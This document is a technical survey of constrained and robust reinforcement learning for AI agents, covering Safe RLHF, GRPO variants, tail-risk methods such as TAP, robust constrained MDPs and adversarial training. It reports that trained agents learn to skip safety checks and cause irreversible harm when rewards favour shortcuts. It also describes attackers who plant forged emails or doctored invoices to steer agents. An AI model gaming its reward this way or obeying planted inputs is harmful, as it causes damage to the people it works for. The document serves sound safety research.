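
### Safe RLHF and its descendants

The usual starting point for language models is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. Besides limiting average harm, it penalizes the policy for moving too far from a reference model, which helps preserve the quality of the language. Li and colleagues classify it as a method that takes a few gradient steps on the policy between updates of λ and has no guarantee about the last policy.

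The model gives one response to each prompt, which makes the theory much tidier than for an agent. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* shows, the best policy for a fixed λ has an explicit formula:

> π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp[(r(x, y) − λ c(x, y)) / β]

Here π_ref is the reference model, r and c are the helpfulness and harm scores of response y to prompt x, and β is the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model. The average harm of this policy never increases as λ rises. A developer can therefore find λ by bisection on a small set of sample prompts, without changing the model's weights.

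The formula applies to complete responses, but the model writes one token at a time. To follow the formula exactly, it would have to sum over every way the response might continue, so practical versions use an approximation. An agent has even more possible continuations because they also include the emails and tool results it might receive, which the developer doesn't control.

One way around the difficulty is to search over written instructions. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, keep the agent's model fixed and improve its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. Each requirement, such as a cap on tool calls or on needless escalation to a person, has its own multiplier. A second model rewrites the prompt after seeing the agent's failures and the current multipliers. In tests on three customer-service domains with two models each, a version of CAPO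 met every threshold in all six combinations. Methods that used fixed weights, or that ranked prompts without weights, each did so in at most one. These results are averages on a test set, and the researchers warn that the method doesn't replace hard safeguards for irreversible actions.

### How group scoring distorts the multiplier

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a popular way to train language models by reinforcement learning. The agent makes a group of attempts at each task, perhaps 32. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The group average replaces the critic, a second network that older methods such as PPO train to predict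 rewards.

Dividing by the standard deviation can undo a change in the multiplier λ if the multiplier is added in the obvious way, by subtracting λ times the harm from each attempt's reward and then standardising the total. In a group with one harmful attempt and an already high λ, that attempt accounts for nearly all the spread in the totals. Doubling λ therefore almost doubles the standard deviation, and the harmful attempt's advantage barely changes.

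Girgis and colleagues show that once each component is on a standard scale, its effective weight is its multiplier times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the total. The weight therefore varies from group to group. A yes-or-no harm that occurs in one attempt out of 32 has a standard deviation of 0.17, against 0.5 for one that occurs in half of them, so the same multiplier gives the rarer harm about a third of the weight. Changing the multiplier for one cost also changes the weights of the reward and every other cost, because all the weights share a denominator.

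Constrained GRPO standardises the reward and each cost separately before combining them, so the multiplier directly sets the weight on a cost. The weights on the reward and the costs always add up to one, so when a limit is badly broken, its cost can determine almost the entire update.

Separate standardisation changes the problem by magnifying a rare harm, and λ is no longer the rate at which the company trades failed tasks for harmful ones. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their update does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. But λ still responds to the real harm rate, so it keeps rising as long as the policy exceeds the limit.

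They first compared the two versions in a small grid world, where an agent has to reach a goal and may step on lava or run its battery low in at most 1% of cases. When they standardised the total, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small, so the agent was more cautious than it needed to be. When they standardised each component first, the rates rose towards the limit, the agent reached the goal more often, and results varied less between runs.

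In a driving simulation, the distortion went the other way. The researchers set a 99% target for each of three rules, including staying on the drivable area. Before reinforcement learning, the model stayed on the drivable area in 78.9% of ordinary test scenes. Training with the total standardised raised this to 88.7%, and standardising each part before combining them instead raised it to 92.8%. With the total standardised, the multiplier for this rule rose nearly to its maximum, but the car kept making progress along the route at the rule's expense.

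Even the better version missed all three targets on the test scenes. A multiplier method built on PPO was better at avoiding collisions (98.6% against 95.7%) and had a slightly higher overall score on the harder scenes. On school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and treated correctness as a constraint. Separate standardisation raised the share of correct answers from 73.1% to 88.7% for their largest model, while the PPO method reached 89.1%. These results are clearer evidence for using separate standardisation within GRPO than for choosing GRPO over older methods.

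### Three ways to limit rare harm

So far we have treated every run as either harmful or harmless. When some harms are much worse than others, the developer has to choose what to limit. For example, three hypothetical agents might lose money in different ways.

| Losses | Average loss per run | Chance of losing over €1,000 | Average loss in the worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 in half of all runs | €50 | 0% | €100 |
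| €5,000 in 1% of runs | €50 | 1% | €5,000 |
| €1 million in 0.4% of runs | €4,000 | 0.4% | €400,000 |

The first two agents meet a limit of €50 on the average loss. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome. If losses over €1,000 may occur in at most 0.5% of runs, the second agent fails and the third passes, because the constraint doesn't measure how far a loss exceeds €1,000. A tail limit accounts for both the frequency and the size of large losses. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst few per cent of runs. If that average may not exceed €1,000 over the worst 1%, only the first agent passes.

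Fine-tuning, or training an existing model on a new task, can weaken the model's safety training. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) limits this with a chance constraint on 5,000 examples of safe answers. At most 5% of them may become much less likely than they were before fine-tuning, meaning that the model's loss on the answer rises by more than 0.1.

A gradient method can't use this rule directly, because the share of violations stays flat and then jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the jump with a ramp that is never below it, so keeping the ramp's average under 5% also keeps the share of violations under 5%. With their settings, the ramp is ten times the rise in loss, or zero if the loss fell. The method therefore limits an average, but a fall in loss on one answer can't cancel a rise on another, much as in the rectified method of Peng and colleagues. Entesari and Fazlyab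 also calculate the smallest correction each step needs, rather than using a multiplier that builds up over time.

In tests reported in September 2026, half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. One Qwen model with four billion parameters gave harmful answers to 35.0% of held-out dangerous prompts before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on a sentiment task raised that rate to 54.6%, while constrained fine-tuning left it at 34.0% and lost less than two points of accuracy. The loss was larger in mathematics, where ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 17.0% to 63.3% and the rate of harmful answers to 63.7%. Constrained fine-tuning held that rate at 36.0% but raised accuracy to only 26.7%.

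Because the limit is relative to a reference model, it preserves that model's faults. The reference version of Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 78.6% of the prompts, and the constrained model did so for 77.6% after the sentiment task. The constraint also applies to the likelihood of stored answers, so an agent could satisfy it and still choose a harmful action in a situation those answers don't cover.

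### Training on the worst runs

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, study agents that do harm while carrying out an innocent request. In one of their tasks, an accounting agent must post bank-fee adjustments from a list exported that morning. The list is usually current, but in one run out of ten, another program has already booked 64 of the entries, and posting them again creates duplicates that nobody can reverse. The agent can first compare the list with the live accounts, but every check slightly lowers its reward.

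Tail-Aware Post-training (TAP), which they published in November 2026, changes how GRPO treats such risks. In place of the average reward it maximises

> (1/β) × log E[exp(β r)]

where r is the reward of a run and β is −2. This quantity, the entropic risk, is the guaranteed reward that a cautious person would accept in exchange for the gamble. In an example by Dong and colleagues, skipping a check saves 0.3 points but brings a 10% chance of losing 1.5. The average loss from skipping is 0.15, so an agent that maximises average reward skips the check. With β at −2, the gamble is as bad as a certain loss of 0.53, and checking is worthwhile.

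During training, TAP standardises the rewards in each group as GRPO does, which gives every run a score z, and then calculates

> advantage = 1 − G × exp(βz) / (sum of exp(βz) over the group)

where G is the number of runs in the group. Imagine ten runs of the invoice agent. Six pay at once without trouble and earn 1.0, three check for an earlier payment and earn 0.7, and one pays at once and turns out to have paid twice, earning −0.7. Under GRPO the advantages are 0.52, −0.08 and −2.9. Those of the seven runs that paid at once add up to 0.24, so training favours paying at once. Under TAP the advantages are 0.99, 0.96 and −8.8. The same seven now add up to −2.9, so training favours checking.

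Standardising the rewards before computing the exponential weights matters here too. As training goes on, the runs in a group become more alike and their rewards bunch together, so weights based on raw rewards would flatten out and TAP would gradually turn back into GRPO. Without standardisation, harm in the risky runs of one model, Gemma-3-4B, rose from 56.9% to 99.6%.

#### The benchmarks

Dong and colleagues built SafeTask, a set of 1,295 tasks in 64 areas of business, with 377 reserved for testing. Claude Sonnet wrote the tasks and Claude Opus reviewed them. A hidden hazard is present in 12.4% of runs on average. The researchers also adapted CAPE-Bench, whose tasks come in pairs that differ in one hidden fact, such as who owns a file. In their version, the hazard has a 10% chance of being present.

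Both sets were designed so that skipping the check earns more reward on average. SafeTask was filtered to keep only tasks with this property, and the penalty for checking in CAPE-Bench was set to produce it. On SafeTask, Qwen and Gemma were also told to use as few tool calls as possible, but OLMo was not. Because the reward favoured skipping the check, it is unsurprising that GRPO taught agents to do so. The experiments show what happens when a reward gives too little weight to a rare harm, but not how often developers write such rewards.

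The table gives the percentage of risky runs (those with the hazard present) in which the agent did harm. "Lagrangian GRPO" is GRPO with a multiplier on the harm rate.

| Model and benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | Lagrangian GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 66.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8 | 99.3 | 97.2 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, SafeTask | 78.9 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 56.9 |
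| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2 | 86.3 | 91.4 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4 | 86.1 | 71.5 | 27.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, CAPE-Bench | 50.6 | 98.6 | 67.6 | 25.4 |

TAP had the lowest harm in every row, and it rarely achieved this by making agents give up on tasks. A refusal earns a low reward, so it also counts among the worst runs, which discourages the agent from declining everything. On SafeTask, agents trained with TAP completed 94% to 99% of the hazard-free runs. The main exception was OLMo on CAPE-Bench, which completed 74.6% of hazard-free runs after TAP and 84.6% after GRPO. Telling the untrained agents to be careful was much less effective. Harm fell by five to nine points on SafeTask and rose slightly on CAPE-Bench.

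Qwen's perfect score comes from a narrow test. Dong and colleagues kept only the kinds of CAPE-Bench task on which the untrained model sometimes checked, which left four kinds and 32 pairs of test tasks. After TAP, the agent asked for permission first in almost every run. On a third benchmark, where a shop's customer may change their mind at the last moment, TAP reduced Qwen's harm from 51.2% to 3.1%. Most results come from a single training run each.

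On SafeTask, harm still occurs in 66.5% of risky runs, or about 8% of all runs. In the bank-fee task, the only risky test run ended in duplicate entries both before training and after TAP. TAP has no ε, so the developer chooses how strongly to weight bad outcomes and then finds out how much harm is left. If the company allowed harm in at most 1% of all runs, Qwen would meet the limit on CAPE-Bench and in the shop, but none of the three models would meet it on SafeTask.

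Greater caution also lowers the average result. In a simple test with historical investment returns, GRPO learned to hold shares and earned an average of 12.2% a year, while TAP learned to hold short-term government bonds and earned 3.3%. An investor who could tolerate an occasional bad year would be better off with a limit on the probability of one than with a fixed aversion to risk.

#### Did the multiplier fail?

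Lagrangian GRPO did little better than plain GRPO on SafeTask, and it did worse for Qwen on CAPE-Bench. Dong and colleagues conclude that adding a constraint to an average reward doesn't solve the problem. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because they don't report how they standardised the combined score, what harm limit they set or how fast the multiplier could change.

Standardisation alone could account for the result. Dong and colleagues prove that when GRPO standardises total reward across a group with one harmful run, that run's advantage approaches a fixed value as the penalty grows, about −5.6 in a group of 32. In groups with no harmful run, the penalty has no effect and training keeps favouring the shortcut. Accordingly, multiplying every negative reward by eight lowered Qwen's harm on SafeTask only from 99.7% to 94.3%. A multiplier applied before standardisation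 would have the same limit. The separate standardisation used by Girgis and colleagues would avoid it. The baseline is named after their method, but the paper does not confirm that the baseline also standardises separately.

The limit may also have been too loose. The hazard is present in 10% of runs on CAPE-Bench, so an agent that does harm whenever it can has an overall harm rate of 10%. Any limit above that would have left the multiplier at zero. Training was also short, at 20 steps on CAPE-Bench and 40 on SafeTask, whereas the multipliers in the driving experiments took about 1,000 steps to bring the car back onto the drivable area.

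A limit on average harm can still restrict rare harm. The hazard appears in 10% of CAPE-Bench runs, so with a yes-or-no score, a 1% limit over all runs permits harm in at most a tenth of the risky ones. TAP did not achieve a rate that low for OLMo or Gemma. In practice, it is difficult to get enough harmful runs to learn from. Dong and colleagues addressed this on CAPE-Bench by drawing the hazard in 40% of training runs and giving those runs less weight, so that the objective still matched a 10% chance. A multiplier method could use the same technique.

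### Bad luck and chosen attacks

In all the TAP experiments, the hazard occurs at random. The accounting agent's list is out of date one time in ten, whatever the agent does. If somebody could make the list out of date every time, an agent that never checks it would do harm in all runs instead of 10%. After TAP, Qwen did harm in about 8% of SafeTask runs when the hazard occurred at random, but in 66.5% of the runs where the hazard was present. Someone able to plant the hazard could expect harm in at least 66.5% of runs, and more if they could also pick the task.

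Tail measures offer some protection against a restricted adversary. Limiting the average harm over the worst 1% of runs is equivalent to limiting the average harm against an adversary who can make any outcome up to 100 times as likely. The entropic risk corresponds to an adversary who can shift the probabilities by any amount but incurs a penalty set by β and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original probabilities.

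Neither adversary can produce an outcome that had no chance of occurring. If no training run contains a forged email from the finance manager, the forgery isn't among the worst 1% of runs, and reweighting the runs can't add it. But a fraudster who thinks of the forgery can attach it to every invoice.

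## Why the worst case breaks the usual method

The usual argument for adjusting a penalty on harm relies on failures and harm being averages over one random environment. This is no longer true when an adversary can pick the most damaging perturbation for each policy, so the argument fails.

The usual model for this case is the robust constrained MDP. Each attack on the invoice agent counts as a separate environment, because a doctored invoice changes what the agent finds when it opens its mail, and every limit must hold in every environment. Most of the theory covers problems so small that a program can list every state and action, and it assumes stationary policies, which choose each action from the current state alone. Language-model agents are far more complicated, but the usual method already runs into trouble on a problem with three states and two actions.

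### How freely the adversary can choose

Suppose a van can reach its depot by a bridge or a tunnel, and an adversary can ice over one of them. The van crashes on 2% of trips over ice and never on a dry road. If the driver tosses a coin to choose the road, the van crashes on 1% of trips, whichever road the adversary ices. But an adversary that can decide on each road separately will ice both, and the van will then crash on 2% of trips. Tossing a coin therefore meets a 1% limit only if the adversary has to leave one road dry.

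A set of environments is rectangular if the adversary's choice in one part of the problem never restricts its choice in another. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for every state and action, so both roads at a fork can be icy. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses separately for every state, but the rules can link its choices for the different actions there. The rules might allow only one icy road at each fork but let the adversary pick again at the next fork. In an r-rectangular set, r shared factors, such as weather and traffic, determine all the transitions, and the adversary sets each factor separately.

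Rectangularity makes the worst case easy to compute. A program can find the worst response at each state without checking whether it is compatible with the responses at other states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* explains how the standard algorithms for ordinary MDPs carry over to this setting. Without any such structure, even approximating the worst-case cost of one fixed policy can be intractable.

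However, a rectangular set usually includes combinations that no real attacker could produce, like the two icy roads. A bound that holds over the larger set is still valid, but the agent may have to fail more tasks to meet it.

### Why failures and harm no longer add up

In an ordinary constrained MDP, a fixed multiplier λ combines failures and harm into a single cost, so finding the best policy for that λ is a standard reinforcement learning problem. In the robust version, the environment where a policy fails most may not be the one where it does the most harm.

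A delivery drone might fail 20% of its deliveries in a headwind and hit something on 1% of flights. In gusty weather, it might fail 5% of deliveries and hit something on 6% of flights. With λ = 2, the robust Lagrangian combines the worst failure rate with the worst harm, giving 20 + 2 × 6 = 32 (leaving out the constant term for the limit). The same sum is 22 in the headwind and 17 in the gusts. No single environment produces 32, so the robust Lagrangian isn't the objective of any ordinary MDP. Measuring failures on untampered inputs doesn't help, because the failures still come from one environment and the harm from another.

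One shortcut is to train a single adversary against the combined cost. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) does this with an adversary that starts from the normal environment and gradually makes it harder. The method did well in inventory management and navigation tasks, but it can miss a violation. In the drone example, the adversary would choose the headwind because its combined cost is 22, compared with 17 for the gusts. Harm in the headwind is only 1%, so under a 2% limit the multiplier would fall, and training would not account for the gusts, where harm is three times the limit.

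The difference between the two worst cases also undermines the usual proof of strong duality, the property that lets a multiplier method find the best feasible policy. That proof uses the frequencies with which a policy visits each state and takes each action. In a single environment, for any two stationary policies, some stationary policy produces the average of their frequencies. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a robust problem where this averaging property fails because each policy faces its own worst environment. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, cite this counterexample as showing that strong duality generally fails, but it shows only that the standard proof doesn't apply.

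Strong duality holds again if the agent can draw a policy at random before each run, the attacker can't see which one it drew, and, as before, some policy is strictly under the limit. Suppose one policy does harm in 10% of runs under the first attack and never under the second, and another policy does the reverse. If the agent draws each with equal probability, the worst-case harm is 5%. The worst-case harm of a mixture is never more than the weighted average of its members' worst cases, so the tradeoff curve between failures and harm is still convex.

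That leaves the task of finding the best policy at a given price, and this turns out to be the harder part.

### When the gradients cancel

Some early methods estimated the worst-case value of a policy and then put it into the ordinary policy-gradient formula. Wang and colleagues argue that the result is not necessarily the gradient of the worst-case cost, because the worst environment changes with the policy. Their method uses the true gradient of the robust Lagrangian. They tested it on three small problems, including a taxi task and a frozen-lake crossing, where the adversary could redirect the agent to any state with a probability of 20% or 30%. Policies from ordinary multiplier training broke the limit in the worst case. Policies from the new method and the earlier approach stayed within it, and those from the new method earned more reward.

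However, they only prove that training approaches a stationary point, where no small change to the policy or the multiplier brings an improvement. In 2024, Kitamura and colleagues showed that such a point can be a poor solution, using an example with two environments and two actions. If an agent always takes the second action, its task cost is highest in one environment and its constraint cost is highest in the other. Taking the first action slightly more often lowers that task cost and raises that constraint cost by the same amount. With λ at 1, the two gradients cancel and training stops, even though always taking the first action would give a lower combined cost.

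A slight change to the example turns the stall into a trap, where every small change in the policy raises the combined cost. Kitamura and colleagues prove that such traps exist for any discount factor γ, the factor by which a cost is multiplied for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, total task cost can't exceed 10, and the trapped policy's combined cost is at least 1.7 above the minimum. For a suitable limit, this happens even when λ is exactly the right multiplier, so tuning λ better wouldn't help.

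### The epigraph form

Kitamura and colleagues proposed to avoid the sum altogether. They used the epigraph form, a standard device in optimisation that turns the objective into another limit. The developer guesses a target y for the failure rate and asks whether any policy meets both the target and the harm bound:

> find the smallest y for which some policy has max{F(π) − y, worst-case harm − ε} ≤ 0

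(In their version, F is also a worst-case cost.) The four policies from the invoice example show how the search works. With ε at 1%, policy C fails 15% of tasks and stays within the harm bound, so targets of 50% and 25% are both reachable. At 12.5%, C misses the target by 2.5 points and policy B exceeds the harm bound by 7 points, so the target is too low. The search tries 18.75% next and keeps halving the interval until it converges on 15%.

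A program can check each target by going through the four policies, but with infinitely many it has to search for the policy that minimises the larger of the two violations. Kitamura and colleagues did this by gradient descent, reducing whichever violation was larger at each step. The method never adds the two gradients, so they can't cancel within a step.

Kitamura and colleagues published a proof that this descent has no bad stopping points, and concluded that the full algorithm always finds a nearly optimal policy. They also tested the algorithm on three kinds of randomly generated problems with five constraints. It quickly found feasible, low-cost policies in all three, while the multiplier methods failed to find a feasible policy in some.

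A later erratum on the paper's first page withdraws the main guarantee because of an error in the proof that descent solves the inner search. The epigraph form is still correct, since it is only another way to write the problem. The test results also stand, but only as evidence about small random problems.

### A trap with three states

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the counterexample, in which descent gets stuck even though the problem has one cost, no constraint and only two possible environments. The lead researcher of the withdrawn proof co-wrote the paper.

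We can picture the three states as a left room, a right room and a toll room, where leaving the toll room costs 1. In the first environment, action a₁ takes the agent from either ordinary room to the left room and keeps it there. Action a₂ takes it from the left room into the toll room, then on to the right room, where it stays. The second environment swaps left and right. The agent starts in each ordinary room with probability 45% and in the toll room with probability 10%. γ is 0.9.

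An agent that always takes a₁ incurs a cost only if it starts in the toll room, so its expected cost is 0.1 in both environments. An agent that always takes a₂ also incurs a cost, one step later, if it starts in the wrong ordinary room. This adds 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405, for a total expected cost of 0.505.

Suppose the a₂ agent starts taking a₁ in one visit out of a hundred to the left room. In the first environment, this sometimes delays the toll, and the cost falls by about 0.0004. In the second environment, the left room was safe, but a₁ takes the agent to the right room, where a₂ leads to the toll, so the cost rises by about 0.07. The worst-case cost is the larger of the two, so it rises. By symmetry, the same happens in the right room. An agent that tosses a coin in every room has a cost of roughly 2, so the worst-case cost rises before it falls between the policy at 0.505 and the better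 one at 0.1.

Kitamura and colleagues prove that descent with small enough steps always stays near 0.505. When the first environment is the worst, a step slightly changes the policy in the left room. The second environment then becomes the worst, so the next step undoes that change and makes a similar one in the right room, and the steps keep alternating this way. Working on one environment at a time keeps the gradients from cancelling within a step, but they still cancel over successive steps.

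The withdrawn proof fails because of this kind of cancellation. It relies on the assumption that if none of the worst-case gradients is close to zero, none of their averages is either, but −1 and 1 average to zero. This proof, from the 2024 paper, replaced an earlier one by Wang, Ho and Petrik that contained a different error.

### Why no algorithm can always succeed

A different algorithm might avoid this trap, but Kitamura and colleagues also prove that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard. An efficient method that worked on every such problem could also be used to solve many well-known problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

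Their proof starts from one of these, called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether a set of variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. An example of a clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

Kitamura and colleagues turn this into a game. The environment sends the agent to a clause, and the agent picks one of its three variables and sets it to true or false. If the value doesn't satisfy the clause, the agent incurs a cost at every later step. Because the policy is stationary, it can't depend on which clause the agent came from, so its choice for x has to be the same for every clause that contains x. The agent can avoid all costs in every environment only if a single assignment satisfies every clause in the list. If no such assignment exists, every policy has a worst-case cost of at least 3.6 when γ is 0.9, compared with a maximum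 below 10. Even a rough approximation to the best policy would therefore show whether such an assignment exists.

The environments in this game aren't rectangular, because the choice of clause also determines which values are costly later. A second construction makes the transitions (s, a)-rectangular and gives each clause its own constraint. A policy can then meet all the constraints only if the formula has a solution. Deciding whether a robust constrained MDP has a feasible policy is therefore NP-hard even with rectangular transitions.

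The second result needs as many constraints as clauses, so it doesn't directly cover an agent with one harm bound. With rectangular transitions and a single bound, feasibility is easy to decide by computing the lowest possible worst-case harm and comparing it with ε.

The clause game needs only one kind of harm, so it is more relevant to a company that faces a list of attacks. The problem stays hard even when the agent can refuse every task, which guarantees that a feasible policy exists. Suppose the agent may decline to play, declining is harmless but counts as a failed task, and ε is zero. The agent can then play every time if the formula has a solution, and has to decline every time if it doesn't. Finding out whether the agent can do any work within the bound is therefore as hard as solving the formula.

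### What NP-hardness means for a developer

NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases. Unless P = NP, which few researchers expect, no efficient method finds a nearly optimal policy in every robust problem of this kind. A paper presenting such a method must rely on extra assumptions or contain a mistake.

A company's particular problem may still be manageable. Solving logical formulas is NP-hard in general, but programs routinely solve very large ones from chip design and software testing. The proof gives no evidence either way on whether attacks on an invoice agent resemble the hardest formulas.

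Finding a good policy can also be much harder than checking one. In the constructions of Kitamura and colleagues, a program can efficiently compute the exact worst-case cost of any policy. When there are only a few environments, it does this by evaluating the policy in each one. A developer can therefore train by whatever method works and use the check to guarantee that the policy meets the limit. But if the policy fails, the developer doesn't know whether any other policy would pass. With a neural network and a large perturbation set, the check itself can be intractable.

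The proof also depends on the agent having no memory. A language-model agent normally keeps the whole run in its input, so it could remember the clause, choose a value that satisfies it, and win the clause game easily. Other problems may still be hard for agents with memory, but this proof is only limited evidence about them.

### When descent does work

Descent gets stuck in the three-room example because two environments are equally bad and require opposite changes. Kitamura and colleagues give two conditions, either of which rules this out as long as the agent has some chance of starting in every state.

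One condition is that every policy has a unique worst-case set of transition probabilities. This holds if the transitions are known and only the costs are uncertain. A developer can also ensure this by penalizing the adversary for moving away from the normal environment, much as the entropic risk in TAP does, with a penalty that leaves the adversary a single best choice. But the penalty weakens the adversary, so the resulting policy may exceed the original bound.

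The other condition allows several worst-case environments, as long as one of them has the highest expected cost for every action in every state. Any change that looks like an improvement in that environment is then an improvement in all the others. Both (s, a)-rectangular and r-rectangular sets meet this condition when there is only one cost. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that descent also works for s-rectangular sets, but this is still open.

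For a developer with a rectangular model, descent can therefore find the policy with the lowest worst-case harm. The guarantee doesn't extend to finding the policy that fails the fewest tasks within a harm bound, because that problem involves both task failures and harm. The number of steps in the guarantee also grows with the eighteenth power of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10¹⁸ for γ = 0.9 before counting the other factors. The result shows that descent will eventually find the lowest-harm policy, but the number of steps is too large to be useful for planning a training run.

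### Replacing the worst perturbation with a distribution

Image classifiers avoid part of this difficulty because they make one decision at a time. Robey and colleagues use an approach they call semi-infinite duality. They write the problem with a separate condition for each perturbation and give each condition its own multiplier. For each image, the multipliers are never negative and add up to one, so they form a probability distribution over perturbations. Training can then sample from this distribution instead of searching for the single worst perturbation.

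They also derive the shape of the distribution:

> probability density of δ = max{0, loss(δ) − μ} / c

Here μ is a cut-off and c makes the total weight equal one. Perturbations with a loss below the cut-off get no weight, and the rest get weight in proportion to how far their loss exceeds it. As the cut-off approaches the maximum loss, the distribution narrows to the worst perturbations. The right cut-off is unknown in practice, so Robey and colleagues set it to zero, which spreads the weight more widely.

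Their algorithm, DALE, repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of images and give each one a perturbation.
2. Move each perturbation several times in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, adding random noise each time. If it leaves the allowed set, move it back to the nearest allowed point.
3. Update the network to reduce its loss on the perturbed images plus a weight ν times its loss on the clean ones.
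4. Raise ν if the average clean loss is above a limit ρ, and lower it otherwise, but never below zero.

Without the noise, the second step is essentially the usual gradient attack. The last step is the usual multiplier update, but DALE reverses the roles in the agent's problem by limiting the loss on clean images and minimising the loss under attack.

The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255.

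| Training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Accuracy under a 20-step attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0 | 0.01 |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.8 | 48.1 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 |
| DALE, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1 | 51.7 |
| DALE with ν fixed at 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |

With ρ at 0.5 or 0.8, DALE beat standard adversarial training on both measures. Robey and colleagues attribute its robustness to the changing weight, but the evidence is mixed, because the network did better on both measures with ν fixed at 0.1 than it did using DALE with ρ at 0.5. The main advantage of the limit is that a developer can choose an acceptable clean loss directly instead of trying a series of weights.

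Using the same sampling to limit harm under attack would be riskier, because the average over attacks can meet the bound even when the worst attack exceeds it. Policy B, for example, does harm in 1% of runs under one attack and 8% under the other. If training weights the attacks in proportion to their harm, as DALE does with its cut-off at zero, the average is about 7.2%. B would then appear to meet a bound of 7.5%, although its worst case is 8%. When the loss under attack is only the objective, there is no limit to break, and the same underestimate may lead to a slightly worse classifier.

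The guarantee of Robey and colleagues also relies on a property that agents lack. They assume a convex loss and a family of networks rich enough that, for any two members, some third network gives nearly the average of their predictions. The third network's loss is then at most slightly above the average of the other two networks' losses. But an agent's early actions determine which states it reaches later, so averaging two policies' action probabilities at each step doesn't average their costs. In the three-room problem, always taking a₂ has a cost of 0.505 and always taking a₁ has a cost of 0.1, but averaging the two policies gives the coin-tossing agent, whose cost is roughly 2.

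### Separate adversaries for the task and the limit

Ganguly and colleagues study agents that act over many steps. They model the problem with two adversaries, one that minimises the agent's reward and another that tries to make the agent break the constraint. The adversaries react to the current state, like a driver who speeds up when another car tries to merge.

Their method, RHC-UCRL, solves a substitute problem with one adversary instead of training two against these separate goals. The adversary tries to lower the reward minus any violation multiplied by a large fixed penalty. In the drone example, with a 2% limit and a penalty of 30 per point, the headwind lowers this total by 20 and the gusts lower it by 5 + 30 × 4 = 125. The adversary therefore chooses the gusts, which Bossens's adversary would not have chosen. If a policy meets the limit whatever the adversary does, the penalty is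 always zero and the adversary can only lower the task reward. One adversary can therefore cover both worst cases, though a policy may still break the limit slightly if doing so gains enough reward.

RHC-UCRL starts without a model of how the environment responds, so it learns one with error bars. In each round, it picks the agent's policy using the most favourable model within the error bars, which encourages exploration. It picks the adversary's policy using the least favourable one. It then runs the two policies against each other and updates the model with the results.

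Ganguly and colleagues prove that, under conditions on how quickly the model learns, the average violation per round and the average shortfall in worst-case performance both shrink towards zero. They add up only the violations, so a very safe round can't offset an unsafe one. But they measure each violation against the adversary that training used in that round, and a different adversary might do more damage to the same policy. The constant in the bound also grows exponentially with the length of a run.

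The proof makes several demanding assumptions. The error bars must contain the true environment with high probability, and the reward and constraint functions must be known. Small changes in the state or in either side's action must also have only proportionally small effects. This last assumption is plausible for a robot but not for an invoice, where one altered digit can send the money to someone else. The method also has to solve two optimisation problems in every round. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that these are hard to solve directly, and in their experiments they approximate the solutions with neural networks.

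They tested RHC-UCRL on two standard simulations. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart while an adversary disturbs the speeds of both, and the constraint limits how far the cart strays from the centre. RHC-UCRL stayed within the limit and earned slightly more reward than a version without the constraint, which broke the limit from about the thousandth round onwards. In Pendulum, the agent has to keep a pendulum upright. RHC-UCRL again stayed within the limit but earned less reward than the unconstrained version, which stayed over the limit. The tests compared RHC-UCRL only with the unconstrained version, so they don't show whether the fixed penalty works better than a multiplier.

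## Training against an attacker in simulated control tasks

Computing the exact worst case for a policy, the neural network that steers a robot, is rarely practical, so researchers train a second program, the attacker, to search for it. The attacker distorts what the policy observes, and researchers train the policy to do better on the distorted runs. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes training the attacker in turns with an agent that has a reward but no limit on harm. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) added the limit. Other researchers have since reused its attackers and trained policies.

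### The training loop

The robots in the study earn reward for moving and incur a cost, which stands in for harm, whenever they break a rule such as a speed limit. The robot's state at each step is a list of numbers that includes its position and speed. The attacker may shift each number by up to r, and the policy receives only the shifted list. The robot still moves from its true state, so the attack can do damage only by changing the policy's actions.

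Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the policy in the simulator while the attacker alters every observation, and record the rewards and the true costs.
2. Update the policy with PPO to increase reward minus λ times cost on these attacked runs, and adjust λ according to how far the cost is from its limit.
3. Update two critics, networks that predict the future reward and the future cost of taking a given action in a given state.
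4. Rebuild the attacker from the new critics and policy, and raise r slightly until it reaches its final value.

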